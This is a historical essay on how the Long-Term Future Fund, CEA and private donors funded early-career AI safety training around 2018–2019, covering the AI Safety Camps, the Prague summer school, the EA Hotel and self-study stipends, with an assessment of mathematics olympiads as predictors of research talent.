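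Some other problems came from moving the full camp forward to April. The organizers rushed documents and spent too little time comparing venues, which may explain why participants liked the location much more than the accommodation. They recorded many more lessons in a 14-page internal document.

Most of the original organizers were exhausted by the end and did not intend to run another camp soon. Some of the participants took over and began planning a second camp with Czech effective altruists, to be held in Prague in October.

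## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for a summer school and three camps

In November 2018, in the first round under its new managers, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Jan Kulveit $21,000 for the second year of a summer school on AI safety that he ran in Prague. Kulveit was also one of the organizers of the second AI Safety Camp. The Fund gave 6,000 Canadian dollars, about $4,500, to Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco for an "unconference" beside the NeurIPS conference in Montreal. The two grants made up more than half of the $45,500 that went to small projects in that round. Over the following year, the Fund made its first three grants to the camp, worth $95,000 in all.

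### A school, an unconference and a camp

Newcomers at the Human-aligned AI Summer School mostly listened to researchers. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School* is a participant's attempt to reconstruct from memory about 15 hours of talks at the first edition. The program had the lectures, coffee breaks, social events and university backing of an academic summer school, and left little time for participants' own research. Students could leave with a better idea of the field's open problems. The camp had neither university backing nor talks by senior researchers. Its participants had less chance to learn from an expert, but could leave with a piece of work for others to inspect.

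The school was easier for a funder to judge, because its quality depended mainly on the speakers and organizers. The managers wanted an event with good intellectual content, participants and logistics. They thought the first school had gone well, based on public materials and on what some of them knew privately about participants' experiences. They were confident enough to fund Kulveit's full request, though they didn't mention whether anyone from the first school had gone on to do research. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* advertised a sixth edition of the school for July 2026, still focused on teaching.

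An unconference has few or no invited lectures, and the participants provide most of the program. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* describes a later edition with moderated discussions, one-on-one meetings and ten-minute "lightning talks". Lummis and DiMarco wanted to bring together AI researchers with and without a background in safety, so many of their guests would already have research careers. The Fund's managers had dealt with some of the organizers and were impressed by the alignment organizations that planned to take part. Lummis and DiMarco had not made a final decision to hold the event, so the Fund made the grant conditional on their going ahead.

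Habryka explained in August 2019 that he had recommended the unconference because the idea was so good that he thought it would be valuable even if Lummis ran it only moderately well. By April 2019 the Fund had received positive testimonials. The 2022 announcement quotes two testimonials from the 2018 and 2019 events, by the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Adam Gleave, who both valued the people they met there. Neither was a newcomer by then, so their praise is little evidence of how well the event worked for beginners.

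The school and the camp were held in the same city with some of the same organizers and participants, and people confused them. The participant's write-up of the school had "camp" in its title until a commenter pointed out that the AI Safety Camp was a different event. The same confusion later affected one of the Fund's decisions.

### The second camp, near Prague

The second camp ran from October 4 to 14, 2018, in Louti, near Prague, after seven weeks of online preparation. Kulveit organized it with Johannes Heidecke and several others, and Remmelt Ellen, from the first camp's core team, advised them. According to the AI Safety Camp's statistics, 27 people took part in ten teams, at a cost of €547 each.

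The new organizers had fixed several of the problems from Gran Canaria. Participants' average rating for food rose from 3.3 to 4.62 out of 5, for accommodation from 3.7 to 4.67, and for team formation from 3.39 to 3.95. The rating for topic generation fell from 4.17 to 3.19, which was worrying because a team with a poor question could waste the whole camp. Still, on a feedback form from the AI Safety Camp, 16 of 21 people gave the top score when asked how likely they were to recommend future camps.

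The AI Safety Camp's list of results has at least one entry for most of the Prague teams. One team wrote software and a paper about agents that receive misleading rewards. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk published a paper on how governments make policy about AI. Another team built a benchmark for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior. A team that made software for visualizing what a learning system responds to reached the final round of EA Grants, but CEA turned it down.

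The list includes comments on how much some of these results owed to the camp. For example, Kulveit, who was also a participant, wrote a post on human values that drew partly on his team's discussions. According to the comment beside that entry, the post probably didn't owe much directly to the camp, since he was busy with other things during the retreat.

### April 2019: $25,000 for a camp near Madrid

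Heidecke applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for a grant for the third camp, which was to combine several weeks of online work with nine days together. Expert advisors would help teams refine their proposals, and the organizers would survey participants right after the camp and at intervals later. The Fund gave him $25,000 in March, about five weeks before the camp began.

Habryka had talked to various past participants and heard "broadly good things across the board". The materials he had seen suggested that the camp encouraged rigorous reasoning and clear explanation. But he didn't know any of the organizers very well, and he was unsure whether he had seen significant good results from the earlier camps. He said he might have missed some because he had become less connected to the European community.

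He recommended the grant largely because Europe had few other places to start alignment work and the camp cost little compared with the good it might do. He also saw a risk that, with so few alternatives, a poor-quality camp could become the main center for AI alignment in Europe and cause lasting problems for the community there.

Habryka thought the grant was most likely to do serious harm through a conflict at the camp. Reviews of past camps had given him the impression that disputes between people had badly affected many participants. That impression is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The organizers of the Gran Canaria camp reported that everyone got along well, and people at the Prague camp rated both their teams and their fellow participants 4.43 out of 5. An average that high is compatible with a few bad experiences, but probably not many. Habryka also expected that some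 people would inevitably not fit in, and wanted the organizers to find them another way to meet alignment researchers.

Nicole Ross had considered funding the camp through EA Grants. She and Habryka agreed that the Fund should fund it instead, and he included her concerns in his explanation. She worried that the camp might put off people who would be very good for AI safety or effective altruism, either because they had a bad experience with someone there or because they were much more talented than the other participants and formed a low opinion of the field. She also warned that a residential event could lead to harm, such as sexual harassment, and to bad publicity. She thought the organizers might need extra support or advice to handle such cases well.

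Habryka wrote that her concerns roughly matched his own. Her point about talent raised a separate problem, because better rules and trained mentors can reduce conflict, but a gap in ability comes from who is admitted. The organizers had accepted about two-thirds of applicants for Prague. They could have narrowed the gap by accepting fewer people, but would have turned away some of the beginners the camp was for.

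The camp ran from April 26 to May 5, with 28 participants in nine teams. It cost about €21,000, or €750 per person. The organizers recorded €21,980 in income, almost exactly the value of $25,000 at the time, so the Fund probably paid for the entire event. Participants rated the research sprint at 4.23, somewhat lower than at the first two camps. The organizers later called this probably their least well-organized camp. They received mixed reports from participants who seemed more advanced, and noted an experienced researcher's rough conclusion that the camp was "on the edge of fundable".

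### August 2019: $41,000 for a new format

Habryka said in April he wanted to engage with the organizers a fair bit more before recommending another grant. He expected them to wait at least six months before applying again. They applied in the next round, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave them $41,000 at the end of August.

They applied to run a program with 25 to 30 places. It would begin with a new stage, a workshop of three or four days where participants would come up with projects and form teams. Several weeks of online work would follow, then a retreat of six or seven days and continued mentoring. The workshop addressed the choice of topics, which participants had rated poorly in Prague.

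The organizers claimed earlier camps had brought several people into the field sooner and led to two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts. They called this evidence anecdotal and acknowledged they could not easily tell what would have happened without the camps. They planned a larger survey of past participants later that year.

The organizers' later list of results includes two papers from the second and third camps that teams presented at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI 2019, a major AI conference. One was the Prague team's paper on misleading rewards, and the other, from Madrid, was about agents that tamper with their own reward signals. If these are the "conference papers" the organizers had in mind, they were respectable results for beginners, but workshops usually accept work more readily than the main conference does. The list has only six blog posts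 from the two camps, though the organizers ask people to add missing ones.

Habryka was more uncertain about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He had received little evidence about either of the last two camps and thought they might not be leading to much good work. He expected most work of this kind to be weak and hadn't looked closely enough at the camp to make an exception for it, though he had no sign that the research was bad.

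Habryka's biggest concern was that participants received too little feedback and mentoring. The camp's website showed that every Prague team had produced something, such as a write-up or a code repository, which he thought was a very good sign. But he found no indication that any alignment researcher had commented on the work. He suspected that the format was part of the reason, since outsiders need a lot of time to understand a repository. Beginners who get no response cannot tell a promising direction from a dead end, and Habryka considered feedback one of the most important things for people new to the field.

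The organizers had already made some changes when he raised this with them. They were renaming the camp the AI Safety Research Program and splitting it into a workshop for choosing topics, which experienced alignment researchers would attend, and a research retreat. This made him more optimistic. He also still thought that the camp was cheap, that Europe had few alternatives, and that some promising people had attended. He recommended the grant for these reasons, but wrote that he would not fund another camp "without spending significantly more time investigating the program".

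The organizers also addressed some of the other concerns. In their application, they listed personal conflict among the dangers, along with the risk that a badly run camp would discourage capable people. To reduce these risks, they provided contact people at the camp and an outside contact whom participants could approach anonymously, and they paid attention to participants' well-being during the online stages. They promised career help and introductions to other organizations after the camp, which partly met Habryka's wish for other routes into the field but would have been less useful to someone who fell out with the organizers and left. None of these measures dealt with Ross's worry about participants who were far more talented than their teammates.

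#### The addendum

After approving the grant, Habryka discovered that he had confused the camp with the Human-aligned AI Summer School, which shared some of its organizers, and that some of the feedback he had received was about the school. He added a note to his explanation saying that he had known even less about the camp than he thought. He also admitted that he had wanted to talk with the organizers before renewing their funding but hadn't had time.

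He didn't say what the feedback had been, or whether he had also relied on it in April. The mistake could have mattered most for his main worry, the camp's supply of mentors. Experienced researchers taught at the school, so a happy student's account of it could easily have made the camp look better supplied with mentors than it was. Without that feedback, his case for the grant rested on the application, the projects on the website, whatever he had heard from actual camp participants, and the planned changes, which were promising but untested.

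With 25 to 30 places, the grant came to between $1,367 and $1,640 per place. The April grant came to about $893 for each person who attended in Madrid. The extra money paid for a second residential event and more contact with experts, which Habryka thought the earlier camps lacked.

#### What the organizers did with the money

The AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019* describes the program, which ran from October 2019 to March 2020. Applicants now had to write a research proposal on a topic in AI safety. The organizers accepted 20 of the 44 applicants who completed the process, fewer than they had planned. If the organizers spent the whole grant and had no other income, the program cost $2,050 per person.

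The participants first spent two weeks commenting on each other's ideas online. They then met for five days at a farm near Oxford, where ten senior researchers, some present for only part of the workshop, gave talks and discussed the proposals with them. By the end, the participants had formed six teams. Each team spent two weeks finishing its proposal and commenting on the others', then worked remotely for ten weeks. At an eight-day retreat near Prague, every team drafted a technical report and a plan for further work.

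One of the organizers had written in 2018 that they might someday try a mixture of the school and the camp, and the new program was close to that. Participants heard from experts before committing to a question, when advice could still help them avoid a bad choice. At Gran Canaria, by contrast, teams had chosen their topics first and then had to find advisors by email. The organizers could also see from the written proposals how each applicant thought about research, and select people partly on the work they planned to do.

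### November 2019: $29,000 for Toronto

The third grant, $29,000 for a camp in Toronto, came less than three months after the August grant. The AI Safety Research Program had only just started, so neither the Fund nor the organizers could yet know whether the new format worked. The Fund called the Toronto camp "AI Safety Camp #5", counting the research program as the fourth, but the camp's own statistics leave out the program and list Toronto as the fourth.

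Habryka (2019) explained the decision in three sentences. He wrote that the reasoning was mostly the same as before, but that he had since contacted more past participants, whose responses were "overall, quite positive". He had also begun to think that programs like the camp were more important than he first believed. He didn't explain why his view had changed, but he had warned at the start of the report that the managers had less time than usual to write up their reasons.

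Contacting more participants was a sensible way to follow up on his August mistake, provided he asked about the right event. It also partly met his own requirement for a closer investigation, though he did not mention talking to the organizers or reviewing the research. People who enjoyed a camp can report whether they learned something or made useful contacts, but they are less able to judge the quality of their work, which he had doubted in August.

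The earlier reasons also applied less well to Toronto than Habryka implied. He had supported the April and August grants partly because Europe had so few opportunities, which didn't apply to Canada. Most of the Toronto organizers were new, and only Ellen had helped organize the first three camps, so favorable reports from past participants were better evidence for the format than for the people who would now run it. Toronto also kept a single retreat, without the Oxford workshop that had made Habryka more optimistic in August.

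*Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020!* invited early-career AI researchers and people from other fields who hoped to switch to AI safety. Attendance was free, and the Fund's grant covered room and board. The organizers planned the camp for early May 2020 and extended the application deadline to January 19.

The COVID-19 pandemic then made an in-person event impossible. By April 18, *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* listed the Toronto event as canceled and reported that the organizers were trying to arrange a virtual camp instead. The virtual camp ran from May 1 to 10.

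The table compares it with the three programs before it, using the organizers' figures.

| Program | Applicants | Accepted | Took part | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, October 2018 | 57 | 37 (65%) | 27 | 10 |
| Madrid, April–May 2019 | 69 | 40 (58%) | 28 | 9 |
| AI Safety Research Program, October 2019–March 2020 | 44 | 20 (45%) | not given | 6 |
| Toronto, held online, May 2020 | 36 | 32 (89%) | 24 | 6 |

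The 40 people accepted for Madrid include seven organizers, so outside applicants were somewhat less likely to get in than the table suggests. Habryka had described the Toronto grant as a continuation of the earlier ones, but the two programs that the Fund supported in August and November had become rather different. The research program rejected more than half of its applicants, while the Toronto organizers accepted nearly everyone.

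Participants rated the online camp 3.83 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.46 for Madrid, although the organizers had reworded the question. They rated their own productivity at only 3.33. They were much more willing to ask a teammate for help than someone from another team (4.33 versus 3.28). The organizers hadn't asked this at the earlier camps, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from meeting online, but teams on separate video calls had fewer chances to get to know each other than teams sharing a hostel.

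The organizers had $40,014, most of it presumably from the Fund, and had expected to spend slightly more than that. They spent only $11,162, since they didn't have to pay for accommodation or meals, and kept the remaining $28,852 for the next camp instead of raising new money. That camp also took place online, from January to May 2021, and had 22 participants. The organizers' statistics list 12 teams, while *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* has accounts from six. The camp cost $10,191, which left the organizers with more than $18,000.

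## The EA Hotel: free board and lodging in place of a stipend

The EA Hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in the north of England, gave beginners free lodging for up to two years, compared with a week or two at the camps. It also provided meals, laundry and a little pocket money. Greg Colbourn, who had also given money to the first camp, bought the 17-bedroom hotel for £130,000 with gains from cryptocurrency and took possession in May 2018. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 1* explains that the price was low because holidaymakers had gone abroad and many of the town's empty hotels had never received permission to become housing.

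### How the hotel worked

Colbourn wanted guests who would study a subject such as AI or programming, do research at a desk, or start a project, all with the aims of effective altruism in mind. They had to pledge to work towards doing the most good they could during their stay. He didn't require results or a detailed grant application. He admitted that this would be fair only if few people applied, which he expected because Blackpool was less attractive than London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

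Guests got a room with a desk, vegan meals, cleaning and £30 a week. Colbourn budgeted £5,700 a year per guest, or £475 a month, for 16 guests in separate rooms. If 35 people shared rooms, the cost would fall to about £4,000 each a year. Neither figure includes the building, which he expected to keep its value. By autumn 2019 the hotel had spent about £110,400 on roughly 7,600 person-days, or about £440 per person per month, which was close to the budget. Residents had contributed £17,900 of the total. A year in Blackpool therefore cost slightly less than Girish Sastry's self-study grant from CEA.

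The EA Hotel asked people who had an income, or enough savings to last more than two years, to pay the cost price of about £10 a day.

Under Colbourn's original plan, four of five trustees had to approve any free stay of more than a month, and the manager could approve shorter ones. In the comments on *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel*, a forum post from spring 2019, Colbourn suggested a starting point for the minimum standard. When the hotel had space, a guest's work should be expected to do at least as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. The standard would rise as the hotel filled up. He acknowledged that such judgments were very uncertain. For beginners in AI safety they were little more than guesses, since the work might not matter for years, or at all.

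By then the hotel was full, with about 20 residents. One critic who read their public profiles found that the most common activity was self-study, usually of something related to AI and often described vaguely. Another saw mainly EA Forum posts and progress through online courses. One resident was writing a novel about AI alignment. Toon Alfrink ran RAISE, an AI safety education project, from the hotel and was also the hotel's part-time interim manager. Colbourn described the hotel as integral to RAISE's progress over six months. Neither RAISE nor the hotel had a standard way to measure how well people were learning AI on their own, though Alfrink wanted to develop one.

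In a survey, the guests averaged 4.6 years of university education and 4.8 years of work experience, and Colbourn put their average age at about 28.

### Ten guests or one researcher

Colbourn had considered giving people money instead. He estimated that a frugal person in London needed about £15,000 a year, more than two and a half times his budget for a guest, and would still have to cook and clean. He was willing to support people elsewhere if they could live as cheaply as his guests, but by spring 2019 nobody had taken up the offer.

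The $100 Prize post, whose writer had booked a stay at the hotel, asked whether it was better for donors to fund one researcher who had passed an established EA organization's hiring process or ten hotel guests who had not. A year at the hotel cost about £6,000. The post assumed that the researcher cost £60,000, a figure the writer admitted making up.

If the researcher's work is worth 1, a share *p* of guests do equally good work, and each of the other guests produces work worth *r*, then the work of ten guests is worth 10 × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*). When *r* is zero, the guests' work is worth more than the researcher's if *p* is more than 10 percent. If the others are slightly useful, with *r* at 0.05, the threshold falls to about 5 percent. If they do slight harm, with *r* at −0.05, it rises to about 14 percent. The writer thought harm was unlikely because residents could warn each other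 about mistakes that a person working alone might miss.

Peter McCluskey won the prize with a comment that favored the one researcher over the ten guests, assuming the guests were chosen at random. He had invested in startups and expected the best 5 percent of early projects to be more than ten times as valuable as the average. He could imagine that the hotel attracted better people than random selection would, but also that it mainly attracted people who weren't good enough for a top organization. His argument holds for a donor who can identify the best 5 percent. But the leading organizations did not seem short of money, according to the post, so it was fairer to compare the hotel with the small projects supported by EA Grants and the EA Meta Fund.

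The calculation also treats each guest's productivity as independent, but guests ate together every day and could make each other more or less productive. *The Case for The EA Hotel*, by a resident, counted living together as an advantage. Effective altruists traveling in Europe had begun to stop in Blackpool, so guests could make contacts that normally required living in an expensive city. Paying the same people to live apart would not have given them these contacts. Colbourn also hoped that a strong group of people studying AI safety would attract others, though he recognized that procrastinators might distract everyone else.

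In 2018, Jonas Vollmer, who later became an advisor to the Long-Term Future Fund, worried that the EA Hotel might become a hub for work that the rest of the community considered too weak to fund. He argued that good projects could usually find a donor willing to cover the cost of living in a big city. He also thought a bad first project in a new area could do more harm than an additional good project could offset.

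Living together could not replace expert supervision either. A forum critic argued that guests worked on very different projects and had reason to be nice to each other, so they would get less useful feedback than in a job or a degree program. Alfrink replied that he gave each guest 15 minutes a week, and conceded that a manager was unlikely to be an expert in the guest's subject. He thought independent work was still better than waiting at home for a mentor to become free. The camps were also short of mentors, but they asked people to present their work after ten days. A guest in Blackpool could spend months on a poor question before anyone qualified to judge it reviewed the work.

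### Why grantmakers hesitated

Oliver Habryka was initially encouraging. In spring 2019 he sent Colbourn his assessment for the Fund, then published it with Colbourn's permission. He thought people would take more intellectual risks if they had somewhere cheap to go when their money ran out. Effective altruists had long talked about a low-cost hub, and he wanted the community to reward someone who had built one. He also expected that only very dedicated people would move to Blackpool. He favored a grant to cover the next year and said he would probably recommend one.

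He still thought the hotel was more likely to do net harm than most projects he had recommended, although he saw little chance of very serious harm. He worried most about the residents' culture. He thought young, dedicated people looking for guidance would be easy targets for anyone who wanted influence over them. Many residents might also have failed to get jobs or grants, and a frustrated, isolated group could end up in conflict with the wider community. Colbourn replied that guests followed the same online discussions as everyone else and often traveled to EA events. Someone who had spent a long time at the hotel added that most residents stayed only some months and that none of the projects seemed especially risky.

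Habryka also doubted that Colbourn wanted to run the hotel day to day, and Colbourn agreed that he didn't, at least in the long term. Alfrink was about to leave, and Colbourn said he couldn't start hiring a full-time manager while funding was so uncertain. The hotel therefore needed a grant to provide the good management that a funder might want to see first.

One commenter wanted somewhat stricter vetting because the hotel was in effect a grantmaker and might support people who accidentally did harm. Someone replied that a high barrier would weaken the hotel as a safety net, especially for people who had just failed at something or criticized powerful institutions. A safety net has to accept people whom others have turned down, which conflicts with a grantmaker's wish to know why they were turned down.

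In October 2019 Colbourn was still talking to the Fund and to EA Grants about what he called "one or two sticking points". *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (2019) announced that the hotel had almost run out of money. Colbourn, encouraged by his exchange with Habryka, had meanwhile spent £47,000 of his own money on the building next door to expand the hotel. He later admitted he had probably been a little too optimistic.

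Nicole Ross then explained publicly why she was not excited to fund the hotel's general costs through EA Grants. Colbourn had encouraged her to do so. Ross had concerns about:

- the hotel's management, including how it selected guests and projects;
- possible "community health" problems, meaning conflict or mistreatment among people in the movement, and the handling of a staffing issue;
- the handling of past publicity, though she recognized that the situations had been very difficult.

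Colbourn thought the criticism of the publicity was a little unfair. *The Economist* and *The Times* had both pursued the story in 2018 without an invitation, and a *Times* reporter who had booked a phone call arrived at the door with a photographer instead. The hotel later declined about 20 media requests. Habryka had believed that the hotel sought newspaper coverage, but he mostly withdrew this criticism after Colbourn explained. A colleague of Ross's at CEA clarified that her own concern was preparing for future inquiries. Colbourn had missed a meeting with a communications advisor because the invitation arrived by email while he was driving to London.

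The other two concerns are harder to judge from outside. Ross didn't name the guests or projects she had doubts about, so Colbourn could only say that he and Ross might have a philosophical disagreement. He said only that he had taken advice on the staffing issue from prominent community members and thought it was settled. CEA's staff said they had raised it with him repeatedly but did not think funders should give ultimatums about a project's employees. Colbourn would have preferred to be told plainly what he had to do to get a grant.

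On community health in general, he pointed out that universities house many students together. A commenter objected that a couple who broke up at the hotel might both stay on, whereas in an ordinary shared flat one of them would probably leave. Ross's colleague also warned against reading too much into the decision, saying that most applicants to EA Grants were turned down and that the hotel had not done anything unusually bad to disqualify itself.

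### What the hotel thought it was worth

The case for the hotel depended on how much more its guests achieved there than they would have elsewhere. Its managers claimed that a stay allowed residents to do, on average, 2.2 times as much EA work. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3* gave a formula that compared a resident with the same person without the hotel (the "counterfactual resident") and with a counterfactual hire. Several readers found the mathematics hard to follow.

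If the 2.2 figure is right, residents would have done about 45 percent as much work without the hotel, so the hotel was responsible for the other 55 percent. An additional year of work then cost about £11,000, not £6,000. One entrant in the $100 competition thought most people could do much better than 45 percent on their own, by living with their parents or finding a cheap room and working part-time. Someone who needed paid work for a quarter of the week would gain only a quarter of a year from a year at the hotel, at a cost of £24,000 per additional year. This was still well below the invented salary of £60,000, but the guest's work would have to be good enough to justify the expense.

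Later in 2019 the hotel reported that it was responsible for over half the value of what its residents had produced. This closely matches the earlier claim, but it came from the residents' own estimates, and people who had lived there free for months were not neutral judges. The critic had suggested a better method, which was to find out what rejected applicants had gone on to do. The reported results included two internships and two jobs at EA organizations. The hotel's most detailed case studies were not all about AI. Derek Foster, for example, had run out of money while studying health economics and came to work on a policy report about happiness.

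Colbourn accepted that his estimates were fuzzy. He compared the hotel to a venture capital portfolio, in which one great success could make up for the rest, and said it was too early in most guests' careers to judge them. That was reasonable after 17 months, but donors therefore had to rely on the managers' ability to choose guests, which Ross doubted.

### After 2019

Small donors kept the hotel open. By early November 2019, more than 50 people had given about £36,000 on top of Colbourn's own money. The latest appeal had raised about £9,500 and residents had paid about £4,000 they owed, which together were enough to keep the hotel running until the beginning of February. Colbourn had been preparing to tell guests that from December they would have to pay rent or leave. Ross had offered to help the hotel find a community and projects manager, and to consider contributing to the salary if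 someone else covered the hotel's general costs. By the time the hotel was ready to hire, CEA was closing EA Grants, so a contribution was no longer possible.

By November 2020 the hotel was called CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research. It announced a new executive director in August 2025. CEEALAR still offers free stays for self-study, research and charitable projects. It reports costs of under £1,100 per person per month, possibly well over twice the 2019 figure without adjusting for inflation. A visitor with friends there put the budget at about $350,000 a year for 20 to 30 people and called it one of the best places to support in AI safety, mostly because of results the visitor expected within three months.

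## Self-study stipends for people with little published research

Unlike the EA Hotel, which gave people somewhere to study, the Long-Term Future Fund gave people money and let them decide where to live. In 2019 it made six grants, totaling $143,000, that its managers justified with little or no reference to published research. The managers relied instead on study plans, school competition results, volunteering, and what they or their friends knew about the applicants.

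| Recipient | Round | Amount | Purpose | Manager who explained the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus Lummis | April | $10,000 | Studying machine learning and AI safety before a PhD | Oliver Habryka |
| Connor Flexman | April | $20,000 | Independent research with John Salvatier | Oliver Habryka |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April | $30,000 | Exploring AI safety concepts through biology | Alex Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | April | $30,000 | Formalizing what an AI system can represent | Alex Zhu |
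| David Girardo | April | $30,000 | Theory of hierarchical abstractions | Alex Zhu |
| Stag Lynn | August | $23,000 | A year of building technical skills | Alex Zhu |

### Orpheus Lummis: a detailed plan and little checking

Lummis had organized the Montreal unconference that the Long-Term Future Fund supported in 2018, and wanted to learn more before starting a PhD in machine learning. The Fund's April report lists seven planned projects, four of them about safety: joining David Krueger's AI safety reading group at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal; studying the alignment literature; starting a public index of safety papers; and possibly attending the next AI Safety Camp.

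The other three were general training. Lummis planned to work through textbooks, including Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's on deep learning and Sutton and Barto's on reinforcement learning, and to build a tool for setting priorities on English Wikipedia. Lummis also planned to write the most important deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which use neural networks, from scratch. Writing one is a good exercise for a beginner working alone, because the beginner or an outsider can run the code and see whether it learns its task. Habryka did not require such a test, only that recipients spend the money in some way on the project they had applied for.

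The unconference was weak evidence that Lummis would complete this plan, because organizing an event with other people is very different from working through a textbook alone. It was more relevant to Habryka's other hope, that Montreal would gain someone who could run events and understand technical safety work.

He felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended that round. He didn't know Lummis very well. He had heard generally positive reviews but had not had time to look into them, and he had seen no clear evidence about Lummis's judgment. With slightly more time, he would probably have talked with Lummis in person. He accepted less checking because the grant was the smallest of the round and seemed unlikely to do much harm.

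The smallest grant the Fund would make was also $10,000. In the forum discussion *long term future fund april 2019 grant decisions* (2019), Habryka said that some applicants had asked for less. He estimated that each grant cost CEA roughly $2,000, mostly in staff time, so very small grants were hard to justify. Someone who needed $3,000 to study textbooks for a few months therefore had to ask for more or look for funding elsewhere.

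Skipping the checks saved little money. Habryka wrote in the same discussion that a manager who had only an application would need at least five more hours, and often ten, to interview the applicant and collect testimonials. A commenter calculated that Habryka was valuing CEA staff time at about $85 an hour. At that rate, five to ten hours cost $425 to $850. If a bad grant achieves nothing, checks on a $10,000 grant pay for themselves once their chance of preventing a bad grant reaches 4 to 9 percent, depending on the hours spent. Checking Lummis would probably have taken fewer hours than checking a complete stranger. But the managers were volunteers with other jobs and had almost 100 applications to consider, so their time was much scarcer than this calculation suggests.

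#### Self-study as protection against capabilities work

Habryka thought time to study and reflect could be exceptionally important for people starting in alignment, particularly those on a conventional academic path. A new PhD student might immediately begin working on AI capabilities, and Habryka believed, with some uncertainty, that such work generally did more harm than good, even when the researcher cared about safety. A few paid months before the PhD could give someone already interested in safety time to think about the wider implications of machine learning research before committing to a topic.

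This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on what the person studies. Lummis's textbooks and programming exercises would have been equally good preparation for capabilities research, so any protection had to come from the reading group and the alignment literature. That protection also had to outlast the $10,000 stipend, because a supervisor's interests and the need to publish influence a PhD student for years. The reading group may therefore have been the most useful part of the plan, since a student in Montreal could keep attending it. Habryka gave no examples of people whom a stipend had kept out of capabilities work.

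### Stag Lynn: a year of study instead of a degree

Zhu recommended a larger grant to Stag Lynn for a much looser plan. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's August report, Lynn would spend a year improving his skills in programming, theoretical neuroscience, game theory and other areas to contribute to AI safety. He would also meet people working on risks to humanity's survival and help at SPARC and ESPR, two summer programs that introduced talented high-school students to effective altruism and AI safety.

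Lynn might also introduce certificates of impact, which would let funders buy credit for good work that someone had already done. He might also work as an unpaid personal assistant to a busy and productive effective altruist. Zhu admitted he wasn't yet sure which projects Lynn would pursue, but thought the result would probably be very valuable.

Zhu considered Lynn smart, productive and altruistic. He argued that Lynn would do more to reduce existential risk by developing his skills and joining the effective altruism community than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. He didn't explain why Lynn couldn't do some of this while studying, or what Lynn would do if the year went badly. Unlike an extra year of independent study, a degree is a fallback for someone who gives up on alignment. PhD programs and many research employers also expect applicants to have a degree.

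Lynn had done useful volunteer work that other people had seen, but it was better evidence of initiative than of research ability because none of it required him to solve a technical problem. He and two others had tried to start a Latvian chapter of effective altruism, and got as far as a website in Latvian. Habryka added that Lynn had helped SPARC and ESPR find and select strong participants, and had suggested curriculum changes that gave students more chances to think independently.

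A stranger could have assessed Lummis's plan, but not Lummis personally. Lynn's plan had little detail, but his supporters knew him well. He received more than twice as much money as Lummis, enough to pay for about three years at the EA Hotel.

### Mathematics olympiads as a predictor

Lynn's one credential that anyone could check was his record in mathematics competitions. He had won a gold medal in the 2015 Latvian Olympiad in Mathematics and finished near the top of several other Latvian and European competitions. Habryka called success in these competitions "one of the best predictors we have" of future progress on the core issues in AI safety.

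He referred readers to his April argument for spending $28,000 on copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that teaches scientific reasoning, for about 650 olympiad contestants. He believed that olympiads selected strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity. The contestants were also young enough to change their plans, and he had seen a lot of altruism and ambition among students at SPARC. These are good reasons to introduce a large group of teenagers to an idea, because the books may have been worth buying even if only a few become interested. Predicting what one person will achieve in alignment requires much stronger evidence.

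One defence of the book grant counts against using olympiad results in this way. When a critic objected that olympiad winners hardly needed lessons in reasoning, a defender replied that the best thinkers were far above the level of a typical contestant. The defender remembered fellow students at Oxford who computed very effectively but could not apply the mathematics or say precisely what they had done.

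#### What happened to olympiad contestants

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. Each country may send up to six students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. Agarwal and Gaule matched the contestants to a database of mathematics PhDs and counted their mathematics publications and citations up to 2015. They then estimated how contestants' later achievements varied with their IMO scores, allowing for differences between countries and years.

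| Later achievement | Difference associated with one more point |
|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 1 percentage point more likely |
| Mathematics publications | 2.6% more |
| Mathematics citations | 4.3% more |
| Speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.1 percentage points more likely |
| Fields Medal | 0.03 percentage points more likely |

The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. A contestant who scored ten points more than another was about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a PhD in mathematics. This is a large difference, since only 22 percent of all contestants earned one. Points on the hardest problems predicted this better than points on the easier ones.

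The differences were largest for exceptional careers. An IMO gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. But only roughly ten contestants (0.2 percent) won the medal, so the true ratio could be considerably higher or lower. The medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which may favor people who showed promise early.

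In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) avoided this problem by looking at 126 scientific prizes and at olympiads in five subjects. They found that about one in 56 IMO gold medalists had won a major prize between 2010 and 2023. The rate was about one in 150 for silver medalists and one in 862 for former Caltech undergraduates, the most successful group among the ten universities they examined. But medalists from the chemistry and biology olympiads were no more likely to win a prize than graduates of those ten universities. An olympiad medal therefore predicts later success much better in some subjects than in others, which is a reason for caution about extending the result to alignment.

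The best support for Habryka's claim is that IMO contestants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than the physics or informatics contestants won in any field. Some of the ability that the IMO measures therefore seems to carry over to other sciences, although IMO contestants won most of their prizes in mathematics.

#### What this implies for alignment

The evidence is most relevant to mathematical work such as agent foundations, and much less relevant to machine learning experiments or policy research. Nobody could have tested Habryka's claim directly in 2019, because the field was so small and most of its researchers had not worked on the problem for long.

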